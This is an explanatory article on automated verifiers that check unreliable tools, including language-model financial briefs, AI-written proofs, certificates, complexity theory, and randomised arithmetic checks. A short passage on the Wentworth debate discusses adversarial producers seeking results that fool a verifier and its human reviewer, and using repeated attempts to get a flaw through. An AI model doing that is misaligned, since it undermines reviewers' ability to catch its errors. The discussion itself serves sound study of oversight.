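# Checking the output of unreliable tools: automated verifiers and the human review they save

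## What does a verifier do, and whose work does it save?

Many tools give results that may be wrong. A calculator can receive a mistyped number, a translation program can garble a sentence, and a language model can produce a figure that appears in no source. Someone usually has to check the result before using it. A verifier is an automated procedure that examines the result and marks suspected errors, so that people have less to check. Interest in verifiers has grown with language models, which can draft reports, program code and mathematical proofs faster than people can read them. Many people say they already check such output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check generative AI output at least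 some of the time.

A language model might draft a one-page brief on three public companies from their quarterly filings with the US securities regulator, which an analyst must check before a client sees it. The brief contains nine figures: each company's revenue, net income and operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) for the latest quarter. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) supposes that an analyst needs ninety minutes to write such a brief by hand, but thirty-four to check the model's draft against the filings and correct two wrong figures. Lijo made up these times for illustration, but the work is familiar. A wrong figure in such a draft rarely looks wrong. It may come from an earlier period, cover the year so far instead of the quarter, or belong to the company in the next column.

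The tool, here the language model, produces the result. The verifier examines the result and either accepts it or flags it. A flag marks an item, or a place within it, that may be wrong. The reviewer, here the analyst, decides what happens to the result. Suppose the model wrote one company's half-year revenue in place of its quarterly revenue. The verifier looks up the quarter's revenue in the filing, gets a different number and flags the figure. The analyst opens the filing, sees that the model read the wrong column, and corrects the number. Producing the draft takes the same work with or without the verifier. The verifier can save only the analyst's work, and how much it saves depends on how closely the analyst still checks the eight figures without a flag.

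### Counting a verifier's mistakes

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a verifier for this sort of figure. US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a machine-readable format that labels every number with its concept, period and unit. VeriFin works out which filed numbers and which formula are needed to answer a question, without relying on the draft answer, then does the calculation and compares the result with the draft. For Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025, it would add research and development (34,550 million dollars) to selling, general and administrative costs (27,601 million) and accept any answer within half a million dollars of 62,151 million. It flags other answers, and it abstains when it cannot establish the numbers or the formula.

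Hall and colleagues ran VeriFin on answers by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to 600 questions of this kind. Their published counts, with a little subtraction, give this table:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct answers | 37 | 560 | 597 |
| Total | 40 | 560 | 600 |

The base rate is the share of results that are wrong before any checking, here 3 in 600, or 0.5%. Recall is the share of real errors that the verifier flags: 3 of 3. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors: 3 of 40, or 7.5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that the verifier flags: 37 of 597, about 6%. (Published papers use these words in different ways. Hall and colleagues mean by precision the share of accepted answers that are correct, which was 100%.)

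An escaped error is one that remains after both the verifier and the reviewer have finished, and the table does not count these. VeriFin flagged all three wrong answers, but three are too few to establish that its recall is perfect. Even with perfect recall, an error could escape, because a reviewer who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may also dismiss a correct alarm.

Low precision does not necessarily mean a verifier is bad, because precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. On the same 600 questions, the smaller model Qwen3-30B gave 231 wrong answers among the 598 on which VeriFin reached a verdict. VeriFin flagged all 231, along with 63 correct answers. Its false-alarm rate was about 17%, higher than with GPT-5.5, but its precision was about 79% because there were many more errors to find. An analyst who switches to a better drafting model should therefore expect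 a larger share of the flags to be false, even if the verifier stays the same.

### What the reviewer still reads

People use verifiers for filtering, triage and highlighting. The same verifier can do all three, but its mistakes cause different kinds of damage in each.

In filtering, the system discards suspect items and the reviewer reads only what passes. This suits tools that produce many candidates, few of them good. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study filtering for AI-written mathematical proofs. A wrong proof that passes takes up some of an expert's time, but the expert may still catch the error. If the verifier flags a valid proof, the proof is lost and nobody finds out, because nobody reads the discards. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on the share of valid proofs they are prepared to lose, then try to discard as many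 invalid ones as possible within it. With the limit at 5%, their method discarded 70% of the invalid solutions to a set of competition problems, against 38% for a method that polls the same model repeatedly and counts the votes. For every 100 invalid proofs, an expert would therefore have about 30 left to read instead of 62. These are best-case figures, because the experimenters chose the cut-off using the test problems themselves.

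Filtering would work badly for the nine-figure brief, because if the verifier deleted a correct revenue figure, the client would get a page without it.

Triage is more natural there. Suspect items get full human review and the rest get little or none, so the analyst looks up the flagged figures in the filings and sends the others on as they stand. A false alarm takes only the minutes needed to look up a correct figure. A miss is much worse, because the wrong figure goes to the client unreviewed. In filtering, a miss is the less serious mistake. A verifier tuned to keep rare valid proofs, even if it passes many bad ones, would therefore be a poor choice for sorting the analyst's figures.

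With highlighting, the reviewer reads the whole item with the suspect places marked. The analyst goes through all nine figures, perhaps starting with the two in yellow. In principle this is the safest arrangement, because the reviewer still reads whatever the verifier missed, but it will probably save the least work. A miss does little harm if the analyst fully checks the seven unmarked figures, and false alarms are then the main nuisance. But if the analyst only glances at those seven, highlighting becomes triage in practice, and the errors the verifier missed get through.

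### Exact checks and learned verifiers

An exact check is proven either to catch every error or to have only a small, known chance of missing one. Examples include recomputing a sum and some checks that use a certificate, which is extra output that a tool supplies to make its result easier to check. A learned verifier is a trained model that judges results, and its error rates are known only from measurement.

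VeriFin uses a language model to help interpret the question, but leaves the final comparison to a solver, a program that determines exactly whether a set of arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Hall and colleagues compared it with a learned verifier, a language model that received the question, the evidence and the answer and had to accept or reject the answer. On Qwen3-30B's answers, the learned verifier accepted 87 of the 232 wrong ones and rejected about 200 of the 368 correct ones. VeriFin accepted none of the wrong ones. The comparison favours VeriFin somewhat, because Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from sums declared in the filings, and VeriFin uses those same declarations. On 67 questions from an independent collection, FinanceBench, it again accepted no wrong answers, but it abstained on 20 of GPT-5.5's answers, leaving the reviewer to check those figures by hand.

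The guarantee also covers only the calculation that someone set up. In one case VeriFin did the arithmetic correctly but flagged a correct answer for fiscal 2025 as wrong, because it had fetched the numbers for 2026.

Someone also has to think of each check. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) planted errors in the financial statements of 43 large US companies and applied fifteen accounting rules, such as that assets must equal liabilities plus equity. The rules raised no false alarms on the 43 clean statements but caught only 52.8% of the errors, because the rest broke relationships the rules didn't cover. Extending the list to thirty rules caught every error but also flagged every clean statement, because some of the added rules did not hold in the data for real companies. One required capital expenditure to equal cash from investing, but cash from investing also includes acquisitions, which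 the data left out.

Learned verifiers can in principle allow for such gaps, but most of those Panda tried did not. In nine of fourteen complete runs, language models flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean statements, typically after adding up the visible lines correctly and treating the omitted ones as an error. Only one run, with Claude Sonnet 4, caught every planted error without a false alarm, and its recall fell to 79% when Panda rounded the planted numbers as real statements do. All the runs used the same prompt, which listed simplified sums to check and may have led to the false alarms, so the results are weak evidence about what these models could do with better instructions.

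Learned verifiers can also miss errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), an experiment on AI-generated code and analysis, even the pooled reviews of different models identified only 56.7% of the planted errors. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) compares rule-based and learned verifiers on 24 dossiers of evidence about computer networks, each altered to contain a defect such as an outdated snapshot. The system's existing exact checks passed all 24 because no rule covered those defects. Two language-model verifiers also passed all 24. A checker with rules for exactly these defects rejected all 24 and accepted the six clean dossiers, but its author knew the defects in advance. A rule is the better choice when a fault is known in advance and easy to define. That leaves learned verifiers with the faults nobody has written a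 rule for, and their record on those is uneven.

### Finding, confirming and repairing

After a verifier flags an output, someone usually still has to find the error, confirm that it is one, and repair it. A verifier may take over one of these jobs and leave the others to people.

A verifier can detect an error without showing where it is. Panda's fifteen rules identified the right line of the accounts for 62.6% of the errors they caught. For the rest, a reviewer would know that something was wrong but would still have to find it. An analyst told only that one of nine figures is wrong still has most of the checking to do. A message that gives the figure, the filed value and the period saves far more work.

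Even when a machine finds the faults, people often still have to confirm them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a verifier for translations of mathematical statements into formal, machine-readable language. Experts sort its flags into faults in the translation, faults in the source and false alarms. In one collection, a numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled "correct", and experts had to examine all 41 to establish that every one had a real defect.

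Nie and colleagues automate part of this step. One component of their system searches a proof for possible errors, both as a whole and in pieces. A separate component judges whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. This division helps because judging one named error is easier than judging a whole proof. On a set of research-level problems, the same model scored 0.90 at judging individual errors and 0.68 at judging whole proofs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

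Repairing the claims a verifier flags can introduce new errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, had a model rewrite the unsupported claims in answers about company filings. In a sample of 300 rewritten claims, 4.1% contained a new error. Their system can instead delete the suspect claims, which avoids new errors but loses content. Without rewriting, the overall accuracy of the answers fell from 71.2% to 63.8%. Automatic repair seems to succeed more often when the flag is precise. When Hall and colleagues simply told Qwen3-30B to revise rejected answers, it recovered 6.5% of them. When they also gave it VeriFin's account of the conflicting numbers, it recovered 46.3% at the first attempt. The two rates come from different sets of answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

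### Minutes saved and errors let through

Another analyst in Lijo's example receives the same draft, reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. That is twenty-eight minutes faster than the colleague who checked it, but the brief goes out with two wrong figures. A useless verifier that accepts everything can produce the same saving, because it never raises a false alarm and, under triage, leaves the analyst nothing to read.

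A figure for time saved means little unless it is reported with the number of errors missed. Lijo proposes timing the whole job with and without the tool, then having an independent auditor look for errors in both finished products without knowing which one was made with the tool. Published results show why both measurements are needed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen because the language model GPT-4 handled it badly. Lijo reports that consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the answer right. Those who had the model and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes, a saving of 30%, but only 60.0% of them were right.

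One explanation is over-trust, which means believing a tool or verifier is more reliable than it is and checking less as a result. Lijo points out that the data cannot settle whether this is the cause, since people who judged the model's reliability correctly might also check little in an experiment where a wrong answer has no consequences for them. A wrong answer in the brief does have consequences, though perhaps not for the analyst. The twenty-eight minutes make more work for whoever later finds the two wrong figures and has to work out what else relied on them.

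## When is checking a result easier than producing it?

A sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Solving one may take an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are unchanged. A puzzle with thirty clues has fifty-one blank squares and nearly 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them, but the person checking has to look at only one. Verifiers would save a great deal of work if every task were like this, but for some tasks checking a result is harder than producing it.

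### Problems whose solutions are quick to check

Complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, has a name for problems like sudoku. The theory looks at how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is more steps than any computer could get through. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and in the class NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. (An ordinary sudoku has a fixed size, so strictly speaking the theory is about puzzles on larger and larger grids.)

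*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives a bigger example. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. Finding such a group is much harder, because there are far too many groups of 300 to try and nobody knows a much better method. Factoring is similar. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Recovering them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes only one multiplication, which a computer can do in a split second.

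Nobody has proved that finding a solution is harder than checking one. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem itself. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, which was still open when Fortnow wrote in December 2026. He believes the two classes differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A fast algorithm for the friends problem, sudoku on large grids or any of tens of thousands of other problems would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Nobody has shown that factoring belongs to this group, so a fast way to factor could exist even if P and NP differ.

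Finding a solution has also turned out to be somewhat easier than many theorists assumed. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a certain kind of logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true. A well-known hypothesis held that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that needs fewer. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent grows roughly like n × log log n / √(log n), which is slower than n, though the number of steps still outgrows every polynomial. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false.

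Whether P equals NP matters little to someone who has a result to check. As Fortnow points out, even if P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and even if it doesn't, existing programs could still solve most of the cases people care about. The practical question is how long it takes to produce a result and how long it takes to check it, at the problem sizes that actually come up.

### When checking costs as much as doing

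*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do, along with some exceptions. One exception is adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes 900 column additions. Any digit of the answer could be wrong, so a checker has to read every digit of both numbers and of the answer. Adding the numbers takes little more work than that, so even a certificate (extra information supplied to make checking easier) would not help much.

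Checking a result can take much less work than producing it only where producing it takes much more work than reading it. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers is one such task, and Freivalds' algorithm, a randomised check, tests the product in about n² steps. It may be possible to prove that multiplying takes more steps than checking. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim to have shown that the best possible multiplication method takes about n^2.25 steps.

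Other tasks in Wei's collection are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

The decision to use the tool should depend on whether a person can check its output faster than they could do the work themselves. The model writes the three-company brief in seconds and the analyst needs far longer to check it, but writing it by hand would take the analyst longer still.

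Wei also notes that some preparation can make checking easier. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and a good set of test cases lets a programming site check a solution without anyone reading the code. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones speeds up checking, but a player who isn't on the list still has to be looked up. Someone has to write the key, so it is most worthwhile when many results need checking against it.

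He also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If he is right, tools will become reliable first at tasks where their output was already easy to check, and people will be left reviewing the rest.

### Sorting, with evidence attached

Most results can't be compared with a known correct answer, but the program that produces a result can sometimes supply evidence for it. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* shows how this works for sorting. Suppose a program receives the list 40, 10, 30, 10 and returns 10, 10, 30, 40. The answer is correct if the numbers never decrease and they are the same numbers that went in, with none lost or added.

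It is easy to check that a sorting program's output is in order. Comparing each number with the next takes N − 1 comparisons for N numbers. But a broken program that returned 10, 10, 10, 40 would pass this check even if those weren't the numbers it was given. Checking that the output is a rearrangement of the input is about as hard as sorting, and the obvious way to do it is to sort the input again and compare the result with the output.

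The difficulty goes away if the program also reports where each number came from. For the correct output it would report the positions 2, 4, 3, 1, meaning that the first number in the output was second in the input, the next was fourth, and so on. This list is the certificate. The checker goes through it once. At each step it confirms that the position exists, that the number there matches the output, and that the position hasn't already been used, then marks it as used. The last check catches the broken program, which would have to reuse position 2 or 4 to account for its third 10.

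For a million numbers, a good sorting method needs around 20 million comparisons, while the check needs a few million simple operations, which is a modest saving. The larger benefit is that people only have to trust the checker. A fast sorting program can be long and intricate, but the checker is fourteen lines that stay the same whichever sorting program it is checking. The article reports a proof that those fourteen lines are correct, made with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Producing the certificate also takes little extra work. In bubblesort, a simple method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers, each swap requires one extra swap to keep the list of positions in step with the numbers.

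The checker never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects a correctly sorted list if the program makes a mistake in the list of positions.

### Certifying algorithms and stranger kinds of proof

A certifying algorithm supplies a certificate with every answer. A small extension turns Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers into a certifying algorithm. For 84 and 30, the extended version returns 6, along with the multipliers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side of that equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

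A certificate can also show that a problem has no solution. Suppose a program has to split wedding guests between two tables so that no one sits with an enemy. If it finds a seating plan, the plan is the certificate. If it reports that no plan exists, it can name an odd number of guests who form a ring in which each is an enemy of the next, such as three guests who all dislike each other. Two of those three would have to share a table, so no plan can work.

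Some negative answers have no such neat certificate, and it is generally harder to show that a problem has no solution than to show that it has one. Programs that solve problems like 3-SAT can certify that a formula can be true by giving values that make it true. To certify that no values work, many of them write out a proof that a simple checker can follow line by line, but nobody can guarantee that the proof will be short.

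Interactive proofs help with some of these claims by replacing the written certificate with a conversation. Suppose someone claims that two maps show different networks, not the same network with the labels changed. The checker secretly picks one map, scrambles its labels and asks the claimant which map the scrambled copy came from. If the networks are different, a claimant with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the copy gives no clue and the claimant can only guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Shamir proved that conversations of this general kind can settle every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Those problems include all of NP and probably many more. The checker does little computation, but whoever answers the questions may have to do an enormous amount.

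Probabilistically checkable proofs let a checker verify a certificate without reading all of it. Sampling an ordinary proof is unreliable because a reader who picks ten lines at random from a thousand has only a 1% chance of finding a single wrong one. In the 1990s Arora, Safra and others showed how to rewrite the certificate for any NP problem so that a false claim leaves faults throughout it. The checker then reads a small number of randomly chosen places, and that number stays the same however long the certificate is. It always accepts a correct certificate for a true claim and rejects a false claim at least half the time, so twenty repetitions bring the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a million. The rewriting works only on claims in a fully formal language, so a person can't review an ordinary report by reading a few random places and expect to catch a single wrong figure.

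### Properties that must hold for every input

All these methods check one answer to one question. Programs often have to work on every input they might receive, which is much harder to check. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 10²² years. A single input can certify that the program is wrong, if the program fails on it, but not that it is right.

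For some properties, there is no general method of checking. The best-known example is halting, which means that a program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program settles the question if it stops, but a program still running after a week might stop later or never.

Turing proved that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Many individual programs can still be checked. A program with no loops or recursion obviously halts, and a programmer can often prove that a more complicated one does too.

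### Can the reviewer ask for another?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth built an argument on this example. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he suggests that people who believe checking is easier have mostly been thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. He writes that they can conclude only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". With halting, checking is harder than producing, because writing some program that halts is trivial but no method can determine whether an arbitrary program does.

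The point about selection is a good one. The halting example is weaker than it looks, because the person writing the program can choose a very simple one, while the checker has to handle any program. Commenters on the post made a version of this objection, and one noted that "verify" normally means checking a claim together with a proof of it, which the program's writer had not supplied. A cleaner example, from another commenter, is that multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is thought to be very hard. The difficulty disappears if the person who made the number also supplies the primes. So the example shows that checking can be harder than producing when the evidence is missing, which is an argument for asking for certificates.

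Another commenter replied that in practice a reviewer doesn't have to judge every candidate. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. If they ask for a program that halts and get one that baffles them, they can send it back. Websites do something similar when they let users write only in a simple markup language, because it is hard to tell whether arbitrary web code is harmless.

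This reply answers the halting example, and it describes how people already handle a lot of delegated work. But it has the same drawback as filtering, because the reviewer will also send back good work that is hard to follow. It also depends on bad results looking doubtful, so a reviewer can miss a wrong figure in a brief that is tidy and seems clear.

The defence of Wentworth's position in the thread starts from there. A producer working against the checker will look for results that fool both the verifier and the person behind it, and each request for another result gives that producer another try. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad results. If a producer submits a hundred bad results, and the verifier's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. The same thing happens without malice when someone keeps regenerating an answer until the verifier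 accepts it.

Repeated attempts are a serious problem for learned verifiers and tired people, but not for the sorting checker, which rejects the hundredth wrong list as reliably as the first. An interactive proof with a one-in-a-million chance of error can also tolerate many retries. So the objection limits what reviewers can gain by asking again when the check is fallible, but it doesn't show that checking is hopeless whenever the producer is hostile.

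The commenter who had suggested sending things back wasn't persuaded that hidden flaws would be so hard to deal with. The commenter argued that even if a flaw is hard to find, someone else could point it out, and confirming it would usually be easy. The commenter cited a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, where laypeople could recognise the trick in entries fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth's side answered that people don't notice the flaws that fool everyone, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

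That is true of flaws in general, but less so in software, where someone can demonstrate a security hole by breaking in. The contest is also weak evidence, because human programmers wrote its entries and the commenter had looked at only some of them. A short list of confirmed flaws doesn't show that there are no others. The exchange leaves open how often a capable producer could get a flaw past a careful reviewer. To find out, someone would have to plant flaws and count how many go undetected.

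### The person still has to say what "correct" means

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth writes that if he thoroughly researched a random item in his house, such as a refrigerator or a keyboard, he expects he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed when he bought it and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws.

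One commenter answered that a purchase only has to make the buyer's life better, even if unlimited research would turn up a better option. That seems right for refrigerators, but it is less reassuring for a financial brief, where a single unnoticed flaw can be serious.

The refrigerator example also shows how far everyday checking is from complexity theory. According to another comment on the post, choosing the best refrigerator isn't a hard problem in the theory's sense, because nobody can describe a computation that would solve it, even with unlimited time. The buyer hasn't said what "best" means. Every check in this section assumes that someone has already defined a correct result. Two short conditions are enough for sorting, but for most work the definition takes much longer to write, and a person has to write it.

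A proof that software is correct can be much harder to write than to check. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* cites a proof that a 1,000-line component of a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, always works correctly. The proof ran to 10,000 lines and took experts more than a person-year, although a computer can check it unaided. Certificates avoid most of that effort, because only the small checker needs a proof, but they still require a specification, an exact statement of what counts as a correct result. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that, for a customer who hires someone to write part of an app, stating in a formal language what the code should do takes at least as much work as writing it. If so, a fast checker saves the customer no work. People also want different things from the same program. Alperen Keles, who writes about software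 verification, doubts that any two people would come up with exactly the same tests for it.

Recent machine-written mathematics shows the same division of labour. In November 2026 Anthropic published a 70-page proof by its model Claude of a conjecture about algebraic calculations that is closely related to P versus NP. A proof assistant had checked every step, but according to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, no human mathematician had checked the proof. The proof assistant confirmed that the argument proves the statement in the formal files, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the claim in the paper. This is probably far less work than reading 70 pages of argument, but it takes someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language.

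A verifier can check that a result is correct, but readers may also want to learn from it, and for that they have to read it themselves. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed OpenAI's 166-page solution to a famous problem about fluids was right, but had so far learned very little from it.

The analyst whose brief contains nine figures has a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose it takes two hours to write rules stating which filing, period and line each figure should come from. Checking and correcting a brief takes thirty-four minutes in Lijo's example, so even if the rules did all of that work, the analyst would not save time overall until the fourth brief. VeriFin avoids much of the work of writing rules because the numbers in company filings already have the labels it needs. For a brief about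 private companies, the analyst would have to find and label the numbers first.

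## How can arithmetic be checked without doing it again?

The sorting checker is fast only because the program also supplies a list of positions, but a quick check of multiplication requires only the two numbers and their product. People who multiplied by hand often used a check called casting out nines, which takes a few seconds and catches most random slips.

### Casting out nines

You can check that 4,827 × 6,593 = 31,824,411 by adding up the digits of each number until one digit remains. The digits of 4,827 add up to 21, and 2 + 1 = 3. The digits of 6,593 add up to 23, which gives 5. Multiplying these two results gives 15, which reduces to 6. The digits of the product add up to 24, which also gives 6, so the product passes.

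Casting out nines works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of the numbers multiplied, so it can be worked out from them and compared with the remainder of the answer being checked. The answer is wrong if the two differ, and either right or off by a multiple of 9 if they match. About one in nine wrong answers would pass if errors were random.

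But errors are often not random. Suppose someone copies the product as 31,842,411, swapping the 2 and the first 4. The digits still add up to 24, so the wrong answer passes, as would any other rearrangement of them. This is a serious gap because people often swap digits when they copy numbers.

Dividing by 11 instead of 9 catches this mistake. To find the remainder, start from the right and alternately add and subtract the digits. For 4,827 this gives 7 − 2 + 8 − 4 = 9. For 6,593 it gives 3 − 9 + 5 − 6 = −7, and adding 11 makes 4. The product should therefore leave the same remainder as 9 × 4 = 36, which is 3. The miscopied answer gives −4, or 7 after adding 11, so the check fails. Mathematicians call the divisor the modulus, and this is a check modulo 11. It catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits, but not every swap of digits two places apart:

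| Product | Remainder modulo 9 (6 expected) | Remainder modulo 11 (3 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 31,824,411 (correct) | 6 | 3 |
| 31,842,411 (neighbouring digits swapped) | 6 | 7 |
| 31,428,411 (digits two places apart swapped) | 6 | 3 |

The last product is too small by 396,000, which is a multiple of both 9 and 11.

These checks also depend on where the reviewer gets the numbers. Someone who types 4,287 instead of 4,827 will get 28,264,191, the correct product of the numbers typed. If a reviewer copies those numbers from the calculator's display, no check will reveal the mistake. A reviewer who takes the numbers from the original document and checks modulo 11 will expect a remainder of 3, get 10 and find the mistake. VeriFin had the same problem when it did correct arithmetic on figures for the wrong year.

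### Choosing the modulus at random

A check with a fixed modulus always misses the same errors, those that are multiples of the modulus. If a faulty calculator always added a multiple of 99 to the correct answer, someone who checked its results modulo 9 and modulo 11 would accept every wrong answer it gave.

The reviewer can avoid this by picking the modulus at random from the 143 three-digit primes after seeing the answer. A wrong eight-digit answer differs from the right one by less than 100 million. A number that small cannot have more than three different three-digit prime factors, because even the four smallest (101, 103, 107 and 109) multiply to more than 121 million. At most 3 of the 143 primes can therefore divide this difference, so the chance of missing the error is at most about 2%. With four independent picks, it falls below one in a million.

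Casting out nines misses one error in nine only if errors are spread evenly, which can't be guaranteed. The 2% limit applies to every possible wrong answer, because the randomness comes from the reviewer's choice of prime and not from the errors. The reviewer has to choose the prime after the tool has given its answer, because a tool given the prime in advance could produce a wrong answer that passes.

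The check saves a lot of work when the numbers are large. Multiplying two 900-digit numbers by the school method takes 810,000 single-digit multiplications. The check takes one small calculation for each of the about 3,600 digits in the two numbers and their product.

### Freivalds' algorithm

Freivalds' algorithm applies the same idea to matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of A by those in a column of B, pair by pair, and adding up the results. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, each of the million entries takes 1,000 multiplications, so the whole product takes a billion.

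Suppose a program returns a matrix C and claims that AB = C. The check has four steps:

1. Make a column r of 1,000 numbers, choosing 0 or 1 for each by a coin toss.
2. Multiply B by r to get a new column, Br.
3. Multiply A by that column to get A(Br), and multiply C by r to get Cr.
4. Compare the two columns. If they differ anywhere, C is wrong. If they agree, accept C or repeat with a new r.

The order of multiplication in the third step saves work because the check never multiplies A by B. It multiplies a matrix by a column three times, each of which takes a million multiplications. One round therefore takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

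The check can miss an error. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 52 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), the 0 cancels the column containing the error, so A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43) and the check misses it. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 52), which exposes the error. Choosing (1, 1) also exposes it but (0, 0) doesn't, so two of the four possible choices of r detect the error.

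A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. Suppose the entry in row i, column j of C is wrong by d. Once coin tosses have set every number in r except the jth, the last toss determines whether d counts towards the difference between A(Br) and Cr in row i. The two possible differences are d apart, so at most one of them can be zero, and the columns differ at least half the time.

A wrong product has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing all 20 rounds, which together take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of the school method. Choosing each number in r from 0 to 99, instead of from 0 and 1, lowers the chance of a miss to at most 1% a round, so three rounds give about the same protection. A correct product always passes.

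A mismatch also shows which row of C is wrong. If the columns differ in their 40th number, row 40 contains an error, and recomputing that row takes only a million multiplications. But many programs work with rounded decimals, so even a correct C may not match exactly. Whoever runs the check has to decide how large a difference to ignore, and errors smaller than that can get through.

### Program checkers

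*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) gives a general definition of checks like these. A program checker takes a program and one input, and checks the program's answer to that input. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must accept the answer. If the answer to this input is wrong, the checker must flag it. In both cases the checker may fail, with a probability that the user can make as small as they like. If the answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may accept the answer or flag it, because it can run the program on other inputs as part of the check.

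The checker must also run faster than any known method of solving the problem, by a margin that grows with the size of the input, not counting the time taken by the program being checked. Otherwise a programmer could "check" a program by writing another one that does the same calculation, and might repeat the same mistake.

Casting out nines doesn't meet this definition, because it accepts the wrong answer 31,842,411 no matter how many times we run it. Freivalds' algorithm meets it, and so does the conversation about two maps from the previous section if the program under test answers the questions.

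A research-grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded projects, places program checking between two older approaches, proving a program correct and testing it on examples. A checker gives a guarantee only for the answer it checks. That is usually all a reviewer needs. The analyst with nine figures, for example, doesn't need to know whether the tool would have been right about a different company.

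Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that some programs can also be made to correct themselves. Suppose a program is meant to multiply any number by 17 but gives wrong answers for 1% of inputs, including x. Asking again will give the same wrong answer. But the user can pick a random number r, ask for 17 × (x + r) and 17 × r, and subtract the second answer from the first. If the numbers wrap around after some maximum, as they do in a computer, each request is equally likely to be any input, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating this five times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to below one in ten thousand, without anyone having to find the fault in the program. The method works only for problems with a suitable algebraic structure and programs that are correct most of the time.

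### Recomputing the statistics in published papers

Readers of a scientific paper often can't repeat its calculations because they don't have the data, but sometimes the paper contains enough numbers to check one against the others. A psychology paper might report a result as "t(28) = 1.90, p = .04". The 28 depends on the number of participants, and the 1.90 measures how far the data depart from what would be expected if there were no real effect. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least that large if there were no effect. The first two numbers determine the third, which should be about .07. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below .05, so this mistake would change the conclusion.

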